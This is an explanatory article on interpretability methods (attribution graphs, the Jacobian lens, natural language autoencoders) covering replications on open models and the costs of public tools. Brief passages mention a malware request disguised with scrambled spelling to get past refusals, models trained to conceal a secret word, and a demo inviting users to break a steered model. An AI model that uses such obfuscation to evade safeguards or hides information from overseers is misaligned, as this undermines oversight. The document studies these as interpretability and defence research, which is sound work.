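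But features are never negative on ordinary text, so pushing them to strongly negative values gives weaker evidence about what they normally do. A reader should try a series of strengths, starting at zero, and run a control of the same size at each one. If the answer shifts gradually in the predicted direction while the control has little effect, the path is well supported. If the answer changes only at an extreme strength, general disruption is a likely explanation. A small effect at zero doesn't by itself refute the graph.

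Graphs are more reliable about short connections than long ones. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the actual effect of removing the first feature from the model. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. They also made the same changes in the substitute model and the original. One layer later, the effects on activations pointed in fairly similar directions in the two models, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. It is therefore better to test a path in several short sections than all at once from beginning to end.

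### What other groups reproduced

Neuronpedia's users had generated almost 5,000 graphs by 13 June 2025, about two weeks after the release. *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and co-authors) reported a total of over 7,000 by August. These figures imply that users made graphs much more slowly after the first two weeks, so some of the early use was probably curiosity. Chanin and colleagues (January 2026) did not give a newer total, and neither did *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026).

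Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind contributed to the August 2025 report. EleutherAI had written its own library for attribution graphs, and Goodfire had built an internal version. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the replications reproduced many of the original findings, but that some parts of the graphs were missing or impossible to interpret. The replications used models much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the behaviours were often less interesting.

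In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, Goodfire chose a task that researchers had already explained. In prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 Small has to complete the second year with a number above 11. A 2023 study had identified neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones. Goodfire trained a CLT with 589,824 features, made a graph for this one prompt, and measured what the graph's most influential features did for about 100 different starting years.

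They found features that promote larger numbers, which broadly agrees with the earlier study. They also found some new features, including one that promotes even numbers after odd ones and whose top-activating examples include the "and" in "pros and cons". The details matched less well. The feature with the strongest effect on one answer, 18, promoted high numbers almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 90. Others worked only in a narrow range, and one had an effect only when the starting year was 11. Another influential feature promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.

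Goodfire suggests that some of the features may be irrelevant to the task in general because they were chosen from a single prompt. For many features, the top-activating examples also disagreed with the measured effects, and the researchers couldn't establish why. So the replication supports using graphs to find relevant features quickly, but gives less support for treating the features in one graph as the model's general method.

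Chanin and colleagues report that circuit-tracer can now work with any language model in the widely used Transformers library, given a simple description of its layers, and that Neuronpedia has added Gemma 3. Each model still needs trained transcoders. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents graphs for a model that accepts images. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) uses the structure of graphs to predict whether a step in a model's written reasoning is correct.

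### Paths that end at an error node

An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones. If an important path leads back to one, the reader learns that something influenced the later features but can't find out what. Lindsey and colleagues report that in many cases error nodes hide the important circuits altogether.

In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a user disguises a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses, and the graph shows refusal features at the start of its reply. But almost every node on the scrambled words is an error node, so the graph can't show how the model recognised the request. Transcoders learn from typical text and often do badly on the unusual text that people studying attacks on a model need to examine.

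Errors also accumulate along a path. If features explain 80% of the input at every step, they explain 64% of a two-step path and 41% of a four-step one. This helps explain why per-layer transcoders can have a similar completeness score to a CLT but a much lower replacement score. On one prompt, per-layer transcoders scored 0.78 for completeness and 0.37 for replacement, while a CLT scored 0.80 and 0.61.

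Newer designs reduce the problem only gradually. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) tested four transcoder designs on 100 prompts. The best one fixes the total number of active features across all layers instead of the number in each layer. With the total held at 360 features per token, this raised the replacement score by 0.04 and the completeness score by 0.008. A third design came second on replacement even though it reconstructed the MLPs worst, because it used 452 features per token and its graphs therefore had more paths for influence. Replacement scores are therefore comparable only between graphs with similar numbers of active features.

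A high replacement score doesn't guarantee that the transcoders can stand in for the model, either. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* distinguishes between reproducing each MLP's output, which the replacement score reflects, and behaving like the original model when all the transcoders run together without corrections. In one experiment in the August 2025 report, the researchers trained GPT-2 transcoders further to match the model's final predictions. The gap in predictions shrank from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705.

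### Adding attention to the graph

Because the method holds attention patterns fixed, a graph can show what information moved from one token to another but not why the model moved it, which is sometimes the most interesting part. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model can predict "Sally" by finding what followed "Aunt" earlier. Ameisen and colleagues' graph for this prompt has edges from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but none that show the importance of "Aunt".

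They had the same problem with a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because of a feature that fires on tokens after "(B)", but not how the model identified 1945 as the right year. Looking further, they found three features that seem to mark correct answers, and steering confirmed that they mattered. Someone who relied on the graph alone would have missed these features. Steering tests that also keep attention fixed, as theirs did, can't detect the omission.

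Attention is hard to explain because of the number of combinations involved. A head attends strongly when something at the current token matches something at an earlier one, so the explanation involves pairs of features. If two tokens have 100 active features each, there are 10,000 pairs for every head. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for explaining attention patterns through these pairs and adding the results to attribution graphs.

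A public interface followed in April 2026. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University trained replacements for both attention and MLPs, and Neuronpedia uses them to generate graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* calls the attention replacements LORSA, short for low-rank sparse attention, and the graphs show them as triangles beside the usual circles. Lin and colleagues explain that selecting a triangle lists the individual features and pairs of features that contributed most to its attention from one position to another. For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the list should include a feature for the current "Aunt" paired with one that marks a token as following "Aunt".

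Lin and colleagues also show a version of the Dallas graph that includes attention. But a graph for Qwen3-1.7B can't supply what is missing from a graph for Gemma-2-2B, since the two models may answer the question differently. The extra units need their own labels and tests, and they approximate the original attention heads just as transcoders approximate MLPs.

Another approach is to train the model so that it uses less attention. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) did this with GPT-2. The altered model needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens and 3.4 times fewer heads than the original to account for 90% of the measured effects. Computing a graph took minutes instead of hours. But the graph describes the altered model, so a researcher who wants to explain the original has to show that the two work in the same way.

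### From one prompt to a general rule

An attribution graph covers a single prompt. Lindsey and colleagues compare it to an execution trace, the record of one run of a computer program. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general.

A single graph also leaves out features whose inactivity matters. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people suppress features for being unable to answer. On a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan, the suppressed features don't appear in the graph, so a reader can't see that their inactivity lets the model answer. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing this prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin, and looking at features that were active on at least one of the two. A Neuronpedia user can make the same comparison with two graphs.

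Addition shows why looking at more than one prompt can matter. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found one path in Claude 3.5 Haiku that estimates the size of the sum and another that works out its last digit. The second path includes what they call lookup-table features, such as one that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. When they suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. If the same pattern had held, suppressing the features for the 9 would have produced 92, but the model answered 91. They warn against reading too much into matches like the 98.

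A short calculation explains why features like these appear. Suppose a feature's input is the sum of one contribution from each number, f(x) + g(y), and the feature fires when the total is positive. For a feature that detects sums of 5, both f(1) + g(4) and f(2) + g(3) have to be positive. Adding these and rearranging gives

[f(1) + g(3)] + [f(2) + g(4)] > 0

so at least one of the brackets is positive, and the feature also fires on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. No single step can therefore produce a general "sum is 5" feature, and something has to come in between. Neurons face the same limit, so the lookup-table features may reflect a real constraint on the model.

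Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark describe addition differently. They found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them through rotations, much as adding hours moves the hand of a clock. Attribution graphs don't recover this shape. Lindsey and colleagues attribute this to transcoder training, which rewards preserving information but not geometry. A transcoder can therefore break a continuous curve into separate features, each covering one part of it.

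The two descriptions may be compatible. Ameisen and colleagues see most of their features as more and less precise versions of the rotation method, though some, such as those for sums beginning with 95, don't fit it. How much a reader can claim depends on how many cases they examine. A graph for 57 + 39, supported by steering, can show that certain features matter for that sum, but not that the model adds by looking up answers in a table.

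Ameisen and colleagues recorded each feature's activity on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99, which exposed mistakes in their labels. Based on ordinary text, they had thought one feature detected sums ending in 5, but it fired only when the two numbers ended in 6 and 9.

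## Repeating and extending a paper's result on an open model

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat that survey of 10,000 sums, because it requires running Claude 3.5 Haiku and recording its activations. Many interpretability papers have the same limit, because a company studies its own commercial model and keeps the weights private. The paper's public tool runs open-weight models and offers at most stored results for the closed model, as Neuronpedia's graph page does for Haiku.

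Some papers are published without code. According to *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, Anthropic released none with its paper on emotion vectors, which are directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations that represent emotions. An outsider rebuilt the method for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and met nine of 11 criteria, but in one test steering had the opposite of the expected effect. The cause could be a bug in the new code, a difference between Llama and Claude, or an error in the original paper.

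A result like this bears on three separate questions: whether the method works as described, whether the effect appears in another model, and whether the original claim about the closed model is true. With an open model, outsiders can almost completely answer whether the method works, and they can look for the effect in as many open models as they have time for. They can collect only indirect evidence about the closed model.

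### How the Jacobian lens works

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, shows how much of a paper's result outsiders can repeat and extend. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, with experiments mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They argue that the model keeps a small set of concepts in a form that it can report and use for multi-step reasoning, while most of its processing happens elsewhere. They compare this set to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe makes information available across the brain.

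The J-lens improves on an older method called the logit lens. The logit lens takes the residual stream h at a middle layer ℓ and decodes it as if it came from the final layer, which gives a ranked list of words. This works poorly in early layers, where the model may represent the same concept along different directions. The J-lens therefore multiplies h by a matrix J before decoding it:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

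Here norm is the model's final normalisation step, W is its output matrix, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. J is an average of derivatives:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

Each entry estimates how much one number in the final layer at token t′ would change if one number in layer ℓ at token t changed slightly. The average covers 1,000 prompts, every starting token t, and every t′ from t onwards. The top words are therefore those that the activation generally makes the model more likely to output, immediately or later.

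Averaging removes effects that depend on the context. If a small push along some direction raises the score for "spider" by 2 in half of the contexts and lowers it by 2 in the rest, the average is zero, and the lens misses the direction even though it matters in every context. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) adds that averaging over tokens favours features that change slowly through the text.

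*J-Space* (2026), a Hugging Face article, gives an example from the open-weight model Gemma 3 4B. The prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", and a good continuation is "eight legs". With the J-lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layers 22 to 24. With the logit lens, "spider" appears only after layer 26.

A word in the list might still play no part in the answer. To test whether it does, Gurnee and colleagues swap concepts. Every token in the vocabulary has its own J-lens vector, so they can measure how strongly an activation points along the vectors for "spider" and "ant" and exchange the two amounts. If V holds the two vectors, V⁺ is its pseudoinverse, and c = V⁺h gives the two amounts, the new activation is

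h′ = h + V(c_swapped − c)

For example, amounts of 3 and 0.5 become 0.5 and 3, and the rest of the activation stays the same. On the spider question, this swap changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6.

Gurnee and colleagues also split each concept's direction into a part that a few J-lens vectors could express, which held only 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder. They then used each part, scaled to the same size, to try to change which item the model reported thinking of. The J-lens part put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

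Other swaps were less reliable. When the researchers swapped countries and asked about their capitals, languages and continents, the answer changed to the right one in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap.

### What Anthropic released

Along with the paper, Anthropic released code, a demonstration on Neuronpedia for open-weight models, and invited commentaries from outside experts. The code, *jacobian-lens*, can fit a lens to a new model and draw an interactive grid showing the top word at every layer and token. It also includes prompts for repeating the experiments. Anthropic does not maintain the code or accept contributions to it.

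Neuronpedia soon offered lenses for 36 models, the largest of which was Llama 70B, so most readers don't need to fit their own. They can also download the lens files from the *jacobian lens* page on Hugging Face. For Claude, readers have only the examples saved in the paper.

The commentaries show how outsiders can influence experiments that they have to rely on Anthropic to run. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the workspace theory that inspired the paper. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they point out that information enters the brain's workspace all at once or not at all, and ask whether the same is true in Claude. Analyses that Anthropic added after the pair's first draft suggest that it is. Given ambiguous evidence, Claude's early layers represented the ambiguity, and later layers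 switched abruptly to one interpretation.

### Checking the code before the claim

A faulty lens can still produce sensible words. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* describes four wrong attempts, all of which gave plausible numbers. One pitfall was that "layer ℓ" can mean the activations entering a block or those leaving it. The developer found the errors only by comparing the results with a published lens. Anyone writing their own version should therefore test it first on a model that already has a published lens.

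Two other checks need no published lens. If J is replaced with the identity matrix, which leaves h unchanged, the output should match the logit lens exactly. The other check moves an activation a small distance ε in each direction along some vector v, runs the rest of the model, and compares the difference with what J predicts:

Jv ≈ [F(h + εv) − F(h − εv)] / 2ε

where F stands for the rest of the model, averaged in the same way as J.

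*JLence*, an independent version that runs on a Mac, passed both checks on four Qwen and Gemma models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. It matched the logit lens exactly, and its errors in the second check were about 0.5–2%. However, the second check can fail even when the code is right. On Gemma 2 9B, the error was 0.5% with ε = 0.1 but 33% with ε = 0.001, because rounding errors were too large relative to such a small difference.

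*JLence* includes another useful check, on the averaging. At the final layer, changing a token's activation affects only that token, so J should be a multiple of the identity matrix. A passage of S tokens has S(S + 1)/2 pairs of a starting token and a token at or after it. Only S of these pairs contribute, so averaging over all pairs gives

S ÷ [S(S + 1)/2] = 2/(S + 1)

Anthropic's code instead adds up the effects on later tokens and averages only over starting tokens, which gives 1 at the final layer. For passages of 128 tokens, the two matrices differ by a factor of 64.5. Both versions give the same swaps and, because normalisation removes the difference, the same lists of words. But if a researcher steers by adding a fixed multiple of a J-lens vector, the change will be 64.5 times larger with one version than with the other, unless the vectors are first scaled to the same length.

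Passing these checks means only that the code follows the formula. Testing whether the words reveal anything about the model requires prompts with a known intermediate step.

### Results on Qwen, Gemma and Llama

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, received an early draft of the paper and tested the method on Qwen 3.6 27B with two junior researchers. Nanda reports in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* that they used 25 prompts instead of 1,000. Each prompt needs one backward pass for each of the 5,120 numbers in the model's residual stream, so 25 prompts require 128,000 passes and 1,000 would require about five million.

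Nanda concluded that the core claims hold for Qwen, but individual results varied. Experiments with several languages and with misspelled words replicated well. Swapping concepts had a weak effect on what the model reported thinking of, and telling it to hold a concept in mind worked moderately well. Tests of rhyme planning and multi-step arithmetic failed. Nanda suspected either mistakes in the experiments or the limits of a weaker model.

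To complete a two-step factual question such as "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model might first identify France and then look up its capital, or it might combine a general association with France and the fact that the answer should be a capital. Swapping "France" for another country would change the answer in both cases. In Claude, swapping the country in the middle layers worked much better than swapping the answer, which suggests that the country is an intermediate step. In Qwen, swapping the answer worked better, but Nanda thinks the questions Qwen could answer were too easy to separate the two explanations. Someone who tried only the country swap would have counted the Qwen result as a successful replication.

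Nanda's group also reported a finding that wasn't in the original paper, about Chinese phrases that are single tokens in Qwen's vocabulary, such as one that means "what does it mean". These tokens appeared in the lens on puns, crossword clues and lines of verse, where the type of text was unclear. When the researchers steered against them, the model recognised puns and wordplay less often. Nanda calls the finding preliminary because the group chose prompts where these tokens were prominent, and because just removing the tokens had little effect. It does suggest that a model's vocabulary limits what the lens can reveal, since a concept without its own token has no vector.

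Readers can also disagree about what a word in the lens means. In a discussion of *a global workspace in language models* on the forum LessWrong, one reader disputed the view that "absolutely" showed agreement. The reader went through layers 18 to 63 in the public interface and found expressions of disbelief, then words of denial, and only then "absolutely", which could have been the start of "absolutely not".

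*JLence* reports that five of six main findings held on its smaller models. For example, swapping France for China in Gemma 2 9B changed the capital to Beijing, the language to Mandarin and the continent to Asia. The same swap shouldn't affect a question about Germany, but the model gave Beijing as Germany's capital with a probability of 0.72, so this control failed. The control also failed on Qwen 2.5 1.5B but passed on the 7B version, where the probability of Beijing was about 0.005. Larger models therefore didn't always do better on the control.

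The finding that most supports the comparison with a workspace did not hold in the smaller models. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped Spanish for French while Claude read a Spanish passage, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as an author in the passage's language, but still continued the passage in Spanish. In the smaller models, the swap also made the continuation French, so it affected routine writing as well as deliberate recall. Removing the main J-lens directions from Gemma 2 9B reduced its multi-step reasoning by 35.6%, but removing random directions reduced it by almost as much, 31.8%.

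*JLence* attributes this to the size of the models and to its simpler way of choosing which directions to remove. It removed one fixed set of directions from Gemma 2 9B. On the Qwen models, it removed the directions most active on each input, but this damaged reasoning no more selectively than removing random ones did. The swaps may also have been too strong. Neuronpedia found that small models are easy to oversteer and that swapping in fewer layers gave the desired result. A fairer test would choose the layers and strength using one set of prompts and measure both recall and routine writing on another.

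Results also vary with model family and training. *Silent Dissent* (2026) compared how well the J-lens and the logit lens revealed an intermediate answer that a model had not stated. The J-lens did much better on two Qwen models but had little advantage on Gemma, with Llama in between. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) studied models that run the same layers several times. In one of these models, the lens showed the language of a passage mainly when the task required it. After the model was trained further on reasoning, the lens showed the language all the time. If training can change a result within one model, a difference between results on Qwen and Claude is weak evidence that either result is wrong.

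A graph of the looped models was also misleading. The lens seemed to detect more content with each repetition, but this can happen simply because later repetitions are closer to the layer the lens was fitted to predict. The trend therefore doesn't show that the model was gradually building up ideas.

### A failure on GPT-2

A self-described beginner compared the J-lens with the logit lens on 60 new prompts, scoring each by how highly it ranked the model's own choice of next token. The beginner reported that the J-lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. In early layers of GPT-2 Small, the J-lens typically ranked that token in the thousands, while the logit lens ranked it between first and 43rd.

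The code passed both checks described earlier. With the identity matrix, its output matched the logit lens's, and in the test with small changes, the largest error was under one part in a million. A faulty derivative is therefore an unlikely explanation. The lens used only 30 passages at first, but using 150 gave much the same result. Leaving out the first 32 tokens of each passage improved the J-lens's ranks in early layers about twentyfold, but it still did worse everywhere.

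The choice of score explains part of this. The J-lens is meant to reveal concepts that the model may use or mention later, so a good lens could do badly at identifying the next token. *JLence* shows that a lens can be better at revealing concepts without being better at predicting the model's output. In the middle layers of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the logit lens agreed with the model's eventual prediction at least as often as the J-lens did. But when the same model was asked about the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower, the J-lens ranked "Paris" between second and fourth in layers 7 to 13, while the logit lens ranked it in the hundreds or thousands.

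The beginner also scored the lenses on five later tokens, which is closer to the J-lens's purpose, and the J-lens did worse again. This result is harder to dismiss, although the words a model is likely to output may differ from those that come next in a particular text. The logit lens is also known to work unusually well on GPT-2.

The failure is good evidence that the J-lens isn't a better choice for every model and every purpose, but it is very weak evidence about Claude. GPT-2 may be too weak to reason through intermediate steps, so there may have been nothing for the lens to find. A more informative experiment would start with two-step questions that GPT-2 answers correctly and confirm with another method, such as steering, that it uses the intermediate step. If the J-lens still missed that step, the lens would be at fault. If GPT-2 couldn't answer such questions, the experiment would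 need a larger model.

One variation nearly produced a false success. After the beginner set all but the largest 1% of the values in J to zero, the J-lens won at seven of 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts, it ranked only nine different tokens first, all fillers such as commas and spaces, which are so common that guessing them scores well. Reading some of the output is an easy way to catch this.

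The J-lens has worked on several model families, so it probably doesn't work only because of something peculiar to Anthropic's models. Gurnee and colleagues also confirmed key results on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. But the evidence that swaps leave routine writing intact still comes mostly from Anthropic, since *JLence* couldn't reproduce that result and Nanda's reported replications don't cover it.

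### Natural language autoencoders

The J-lens produces only single tokens. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in sentences, which can express how concepts relate. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, explain that it consists of two models. The activation verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the activation reconstructor tries to recover the activation from that text alone. If h is the original and ĥ the reconstruction, training rewards the verbalizer for making

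−‖h − ĥ‖²

as high as possible, so that the text preserves the information in the activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes an earlier stage that makes this training stable. Both models first learn from activations paired with summaries, written by Claude, of the text that came before.

The reward doesn't require the text to be true. Suppose a prompt mentions a cat and the verbalizer writes "a story about a black cat". If the reconstructor recovers the activation equally well with or without "black", training doesn't push the verbalizer to drop the word. Lin and Chanin warn users about such invented details, which they call confabulation. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that training for reconstruction made explanations more informative but also increased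 confabulation and bad writing. In their alternative, the verbalizer still describes a single activation, but a second model estimates the range of activations that would fit the description instead of guessing just one. The verbalizer's reward depends on how likely the real activation is within that range. On Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, this method kept the gains in information and limited the increase in confabulation and bad writing.

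Readers should test each detail of an explanation separately. Anthropic trained NLAs for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Neuronpedia's interface for them lets visitors edit both sides of a conversation, so they can change "cat" to "dog" in the assistant's reply and ask for an explanation of the new word. If the explanation changes from a black cat to a black dog, the activation probably carries information about the animal, but "black" remains suspect. Adding a colour to the prompt would show whether the explanation can track colour at all.

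Tests with known answers are stronger. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used models that other researchers had trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from the altered model's and gave the difference to an NLA. The NLA's explanations contained the secret word for most of the altered models. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) follows Anthropic's published recipe to train an NLA for Qwen3-8B and tests it on English essays by speakers of nine other languages. The researchers know each writer's native language, which the essays don't state, so they can count how often the NLA identifies it correctly.

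Andy Xu, an outsider, trained an NLA for a much smaller Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. Neuronpedia found it "surprisingly workable" for simple concepts but could not reproduce poetry planning, in which a model chooses a rhyme before writing the line that leads to it. The model may be too small to plan rhymes, or the NLA may be unable to describe its plans. A reader could first check whether the model's couplets rhyme more often than chance, since otherwise there is probably no plan to find. If they do rhyme that often, a J-lens swap could test for a plan without using the NLA. A successful swap would mean that the NLA had missed the plan, but a failed swap wouldn't settle the question, because Nanda's J-lens test of rhyme planning failed on a model about 18 times larger, for reasons that are still unclear.

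### The Assistant Axis

Chanin and colleagues describe a demonstration of the Assistant Axis, a direction in a model's activations related to its usual role as a helpful assistant. It runs two copies of Llama 70B side by side, an ordinary one and one with a limit on how far its activations can drift from that role. Anthropic and Neuronpedia present the limited copy as less likely to flatter users or produce harmful replies, and they invite visitors to test this by trying to break it.

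Since Llama is an open-weight model, a reader who doubts the demonstration can rerun the comparison independently. One harmful reply from the limited copy would show that the protection can fail, which Chanin and colleagues already acknowledge. To find out whether the protection helps, the reader would need to send both copies the same prompts, chosen in advance, and count the harmful replies from each. Including ordinary requests would help show whether the limit makes the model less useful.

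### Building on published data and tools

Readers can also use these sites as a source of data for new research. Neuronpedia has an API that lets programs request NLA explanations. For large studies of features, it offers bulk downloads of top-activating examples, labels and other data. Lin and colleagues describe an independent site that compares any two Neuronpedia features side by side, such as one from Gemma 3 4B before instruction tuning and one from after.

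A common file format lets other researchers write tools for existing graphs. Michael Kenney's *circuit-motifs* loads any attribution graph in Neuronpedia's format and looks for motifs, small patterns of connections that biologists also study in networks of genes. In one motif, the feed-forward loop, A affects C both directly and through B. In the Dallas graph, "Dallas" would promote "Austin" both directly and through Texas. Kenney's tool could find such loops across many graphs, but the counts need careful comparison. Attribution graphs have no cycles, so any three nodes that are all connected form a feed-forward loop. A random network that allows cycles would contain fewer of these loops, so comparing against one would make them seem unusually common in attribution graphs just because those graphs have no cycles. Stricter pruning also removes edges and therefore loops, so the graphs being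 compared should use the same pruning thresholds.

Lin and Chanin combined two kinds of tool by giving the directions of SAE features to Gemma's verbalizer, which had learned to describe whole activations. It produced reasonable labels for some features, though they don't know why and call the experiment unscientific. They also tried using NLAs to score existing labels. When they turned a label into an activation and compared that activation with the feature's direction, the score was nearly always very bad. Comparing the label with the verbalizer's own description worked somewhat better.

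Francesco Zaffino extended this to models that have no NLA. As Lin and Chanin explain, Zaffino's method converts a feature from one model into the activations of another and uses the second model's NLA to describe it. Zaffino also makes the feature's direction look more like an ordinary activation, which reduces the influence of the model's quirks on the explanation. An error in the SAE, the conversion or the NLA could make the resulting label wrong, so it needs the same tests on new text as any other automatic label.

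Neuronpedia also hosts outside contributions. Adam Karvonen supplied SAEs for four sizes of Qwen 3, and Caleb DeLeeuw trained experimental NLAs for a small Gemma 4 model on a consumer graphics card with 4 GB of memory. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, published on Hugging Face instead, has lenses for models of up to 122 billion parameters. For each model, it pairs an ordinary J-lens with a version that calculates derivatives by a different rule, so readers can test whether a result depends on that choice. *Says Left, Reaches Right* (2026) extended the J-lens to a model that writes a plan and then controls a robot arm. Editing the concepts in the lens changed the side named in the plan in 88% of cases, but the researchers concluded that the plan and the arm's movements don't share a workspace.

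### The Texas circuit without transcoders

In January 2026, Arora and colleagues repeated one of Anthropic's best-known results with a different method and model to find out whether attribution graphs need transcoders. Their method connects the model's own neurons, so there are no transcoders to train and no error nodes from inaccurate reconstruction.

They first looked for small groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that make verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the parents are". To test a group, they replaced every other neuron's activation with its average and measured m, the score of the correct verb minus that of the incorrect one. They defined the group's faithfulness as

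[m(group) − m(none)] / [m(whole model) − m(none)]

where "none" means that every neuron is set to its average. If m is 4 for the whole model, 0 with no neurons and 3.6 with the group, its faithfulness is 0.9. About 100 neurons, out of roughly 459,000 in the model, were enough to control the choice of verb, and with about 200 the faithfulness was nearly perfect.

This success depended on where and how Arora and colleagues measured. Earlier studies had used the MLP's output, which combines its neurons' activations. Using the activations themselves made the groups about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues also replaced the usual way of estimating each neuron's importance with RelP, which needs one backward pass instead of the ten needed by their version of the usual method.

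They then asked an instruction-tuned version of the model 50 questions about state capitals. For the question about Dallas, the method found 257 important neurons. The researchers selected 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, which matched the categories in Anthropic's graph, including "Texas" and "saying a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. Steering changed the model's top answer for every group except the one for the general concept of a state. For most of the 50 questions, changing one neuron was enough to make the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

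This study used neither Claude nor transcoders, so the two-step path is unlikely to be an artifact of transcoders. The match between the groups is weaker evidence, because the researchers knew Anthropic's categories when they chose and sorted the 23 neurons. The single neuron is more convincing, because they selected it on one question and its effect carried over to most of the others. They also adapted the circuit-tracer interface, so readers can explore the neuron circuits much as they would Anthropic's graphs.

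## What it costs to run a public tool

Arora and colleagues saved a lot of work by adapting an existing interface, but someone still has to pay for a public tool's computers and the people who maintain it. The publisher pays once to compute the feature pages and labels, and the cost depends on the number of features, the amount of text and the price of the labelling model. Storage and traffic costs depend on the size of each page and the number of readers. GPUs, the processors that run large models, cost money for every hour they are kept available for visitors' text, even when idle, and larger models need more of them. People write the interface, add new models and answer users' questions, and their time is often the largest cost.

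### Computing the pages and labels

After Google released Gemma Scope, Decode Research planned to make 40 million feature pages for Neuronpedia, each with an automatic label. It had made about a fifth of them when it applied for the grant described in Manifund's *Decode Research compute for generating dashboards*. Decode expected to spend the whole grant on computing, but the application doesn't state the amount. The only likely cause of failure it named was something like a tenfold rise in prices.

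The cost of labelling features depends heavily on which model writes the labels. If the model reads 2,000 tokens of examples for each feature, 40 million labels require 80 billion tokens. As a rough estimate, that would cost $8,000 at 10 cents per million tokens, or $240,000 at $3 per million. Both prices are assumptions, and the calculation leaves out the text that the model writes. Lin and Chanin warn that labelling with a frontier model can be expensive and that scoring the labels costs even more. They list lower cost as a possible benefit of labelling features with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead, since its verbalizer is cheaper to run.

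A publisher with little money could label only the features that readers open. But readers couldn't find the unlabeled features by searching the labels, so they would never open many of them.

### Storage and traffic

Storing the finished pages costs much less. In March 2025, Lin said Neuronpedia's public data took up more than 4 terabytes and covered over 60 million features, 50 million labels and three billion activations. That is about 50 activations and 67 kilobytes per feature. The total is this small because feature browsers keep only a sample of each feature's activations.

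Suppose a cloud company charges $25 a month to store a terabyte and $90 to send one to readers. An SAE with 262,144 features would take up about 18 gigabytes at 67 kilobytes per feature, and storing it would cost about $5 a year. If 10,000 visitors each opened 20 pages, the traffic would add about $1.20. Storing all 4 terabytes would cost $100 a month, and each researcher who downloaded everything would add $360. A searchable site also needs a database server that runs all the time, which costs more than storing plain files.

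### Keeping a model online

Live inference is expensive because the model has to stay in a GPU's memory between requests. Take a model with 27 billion parameters. At two bytes each, the parameters occupy 54 gigabytes, so they fit on a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. In late November 2025, the rental companies Lambda, Runpod and Vast AI charged an average of about two cents an hour per gigabyte of GPU memory. At that price, one month costs

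80 GB × $0.02 × 730 hours ≈ $1,170

or about $14,000 a year. Rental prices change, and the estimate changes in proportion. They also vary a lot between GPUs. At the same time, Runpod rented out an older GPU for 40 cents an hour, or about $290 a month, which was enough for a steering demonstration with a model of seven billion parameters. The price halved for a GPU that the company could take back at any moment, but a public site on such a machine may go offline without warning.

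The remaining 26 gigabytes on the larger GPU fill up quickly. The server keeps intermediate results for every token in each visitor's conversation, and the interpretability software needs space too. If the model represents each token with 5,120 numbers, as Qwen 3.6 27B does, an SAE with 262,144 features takes up

2 × 262,144 × 5,120 × 2 bytes ≈ 5.4 GB

because it has one set of weights for detecting features and another for rebuilding the activations. With SAEs at five layers, there would be no room left for conversations. An NLA needs a verbalizer as well as the model it describes, so if the two are the same size, the memory for parameters doubles. An operator can save memory by storing parameters at lower precision, but this slightly changes the activations that readers came to study.

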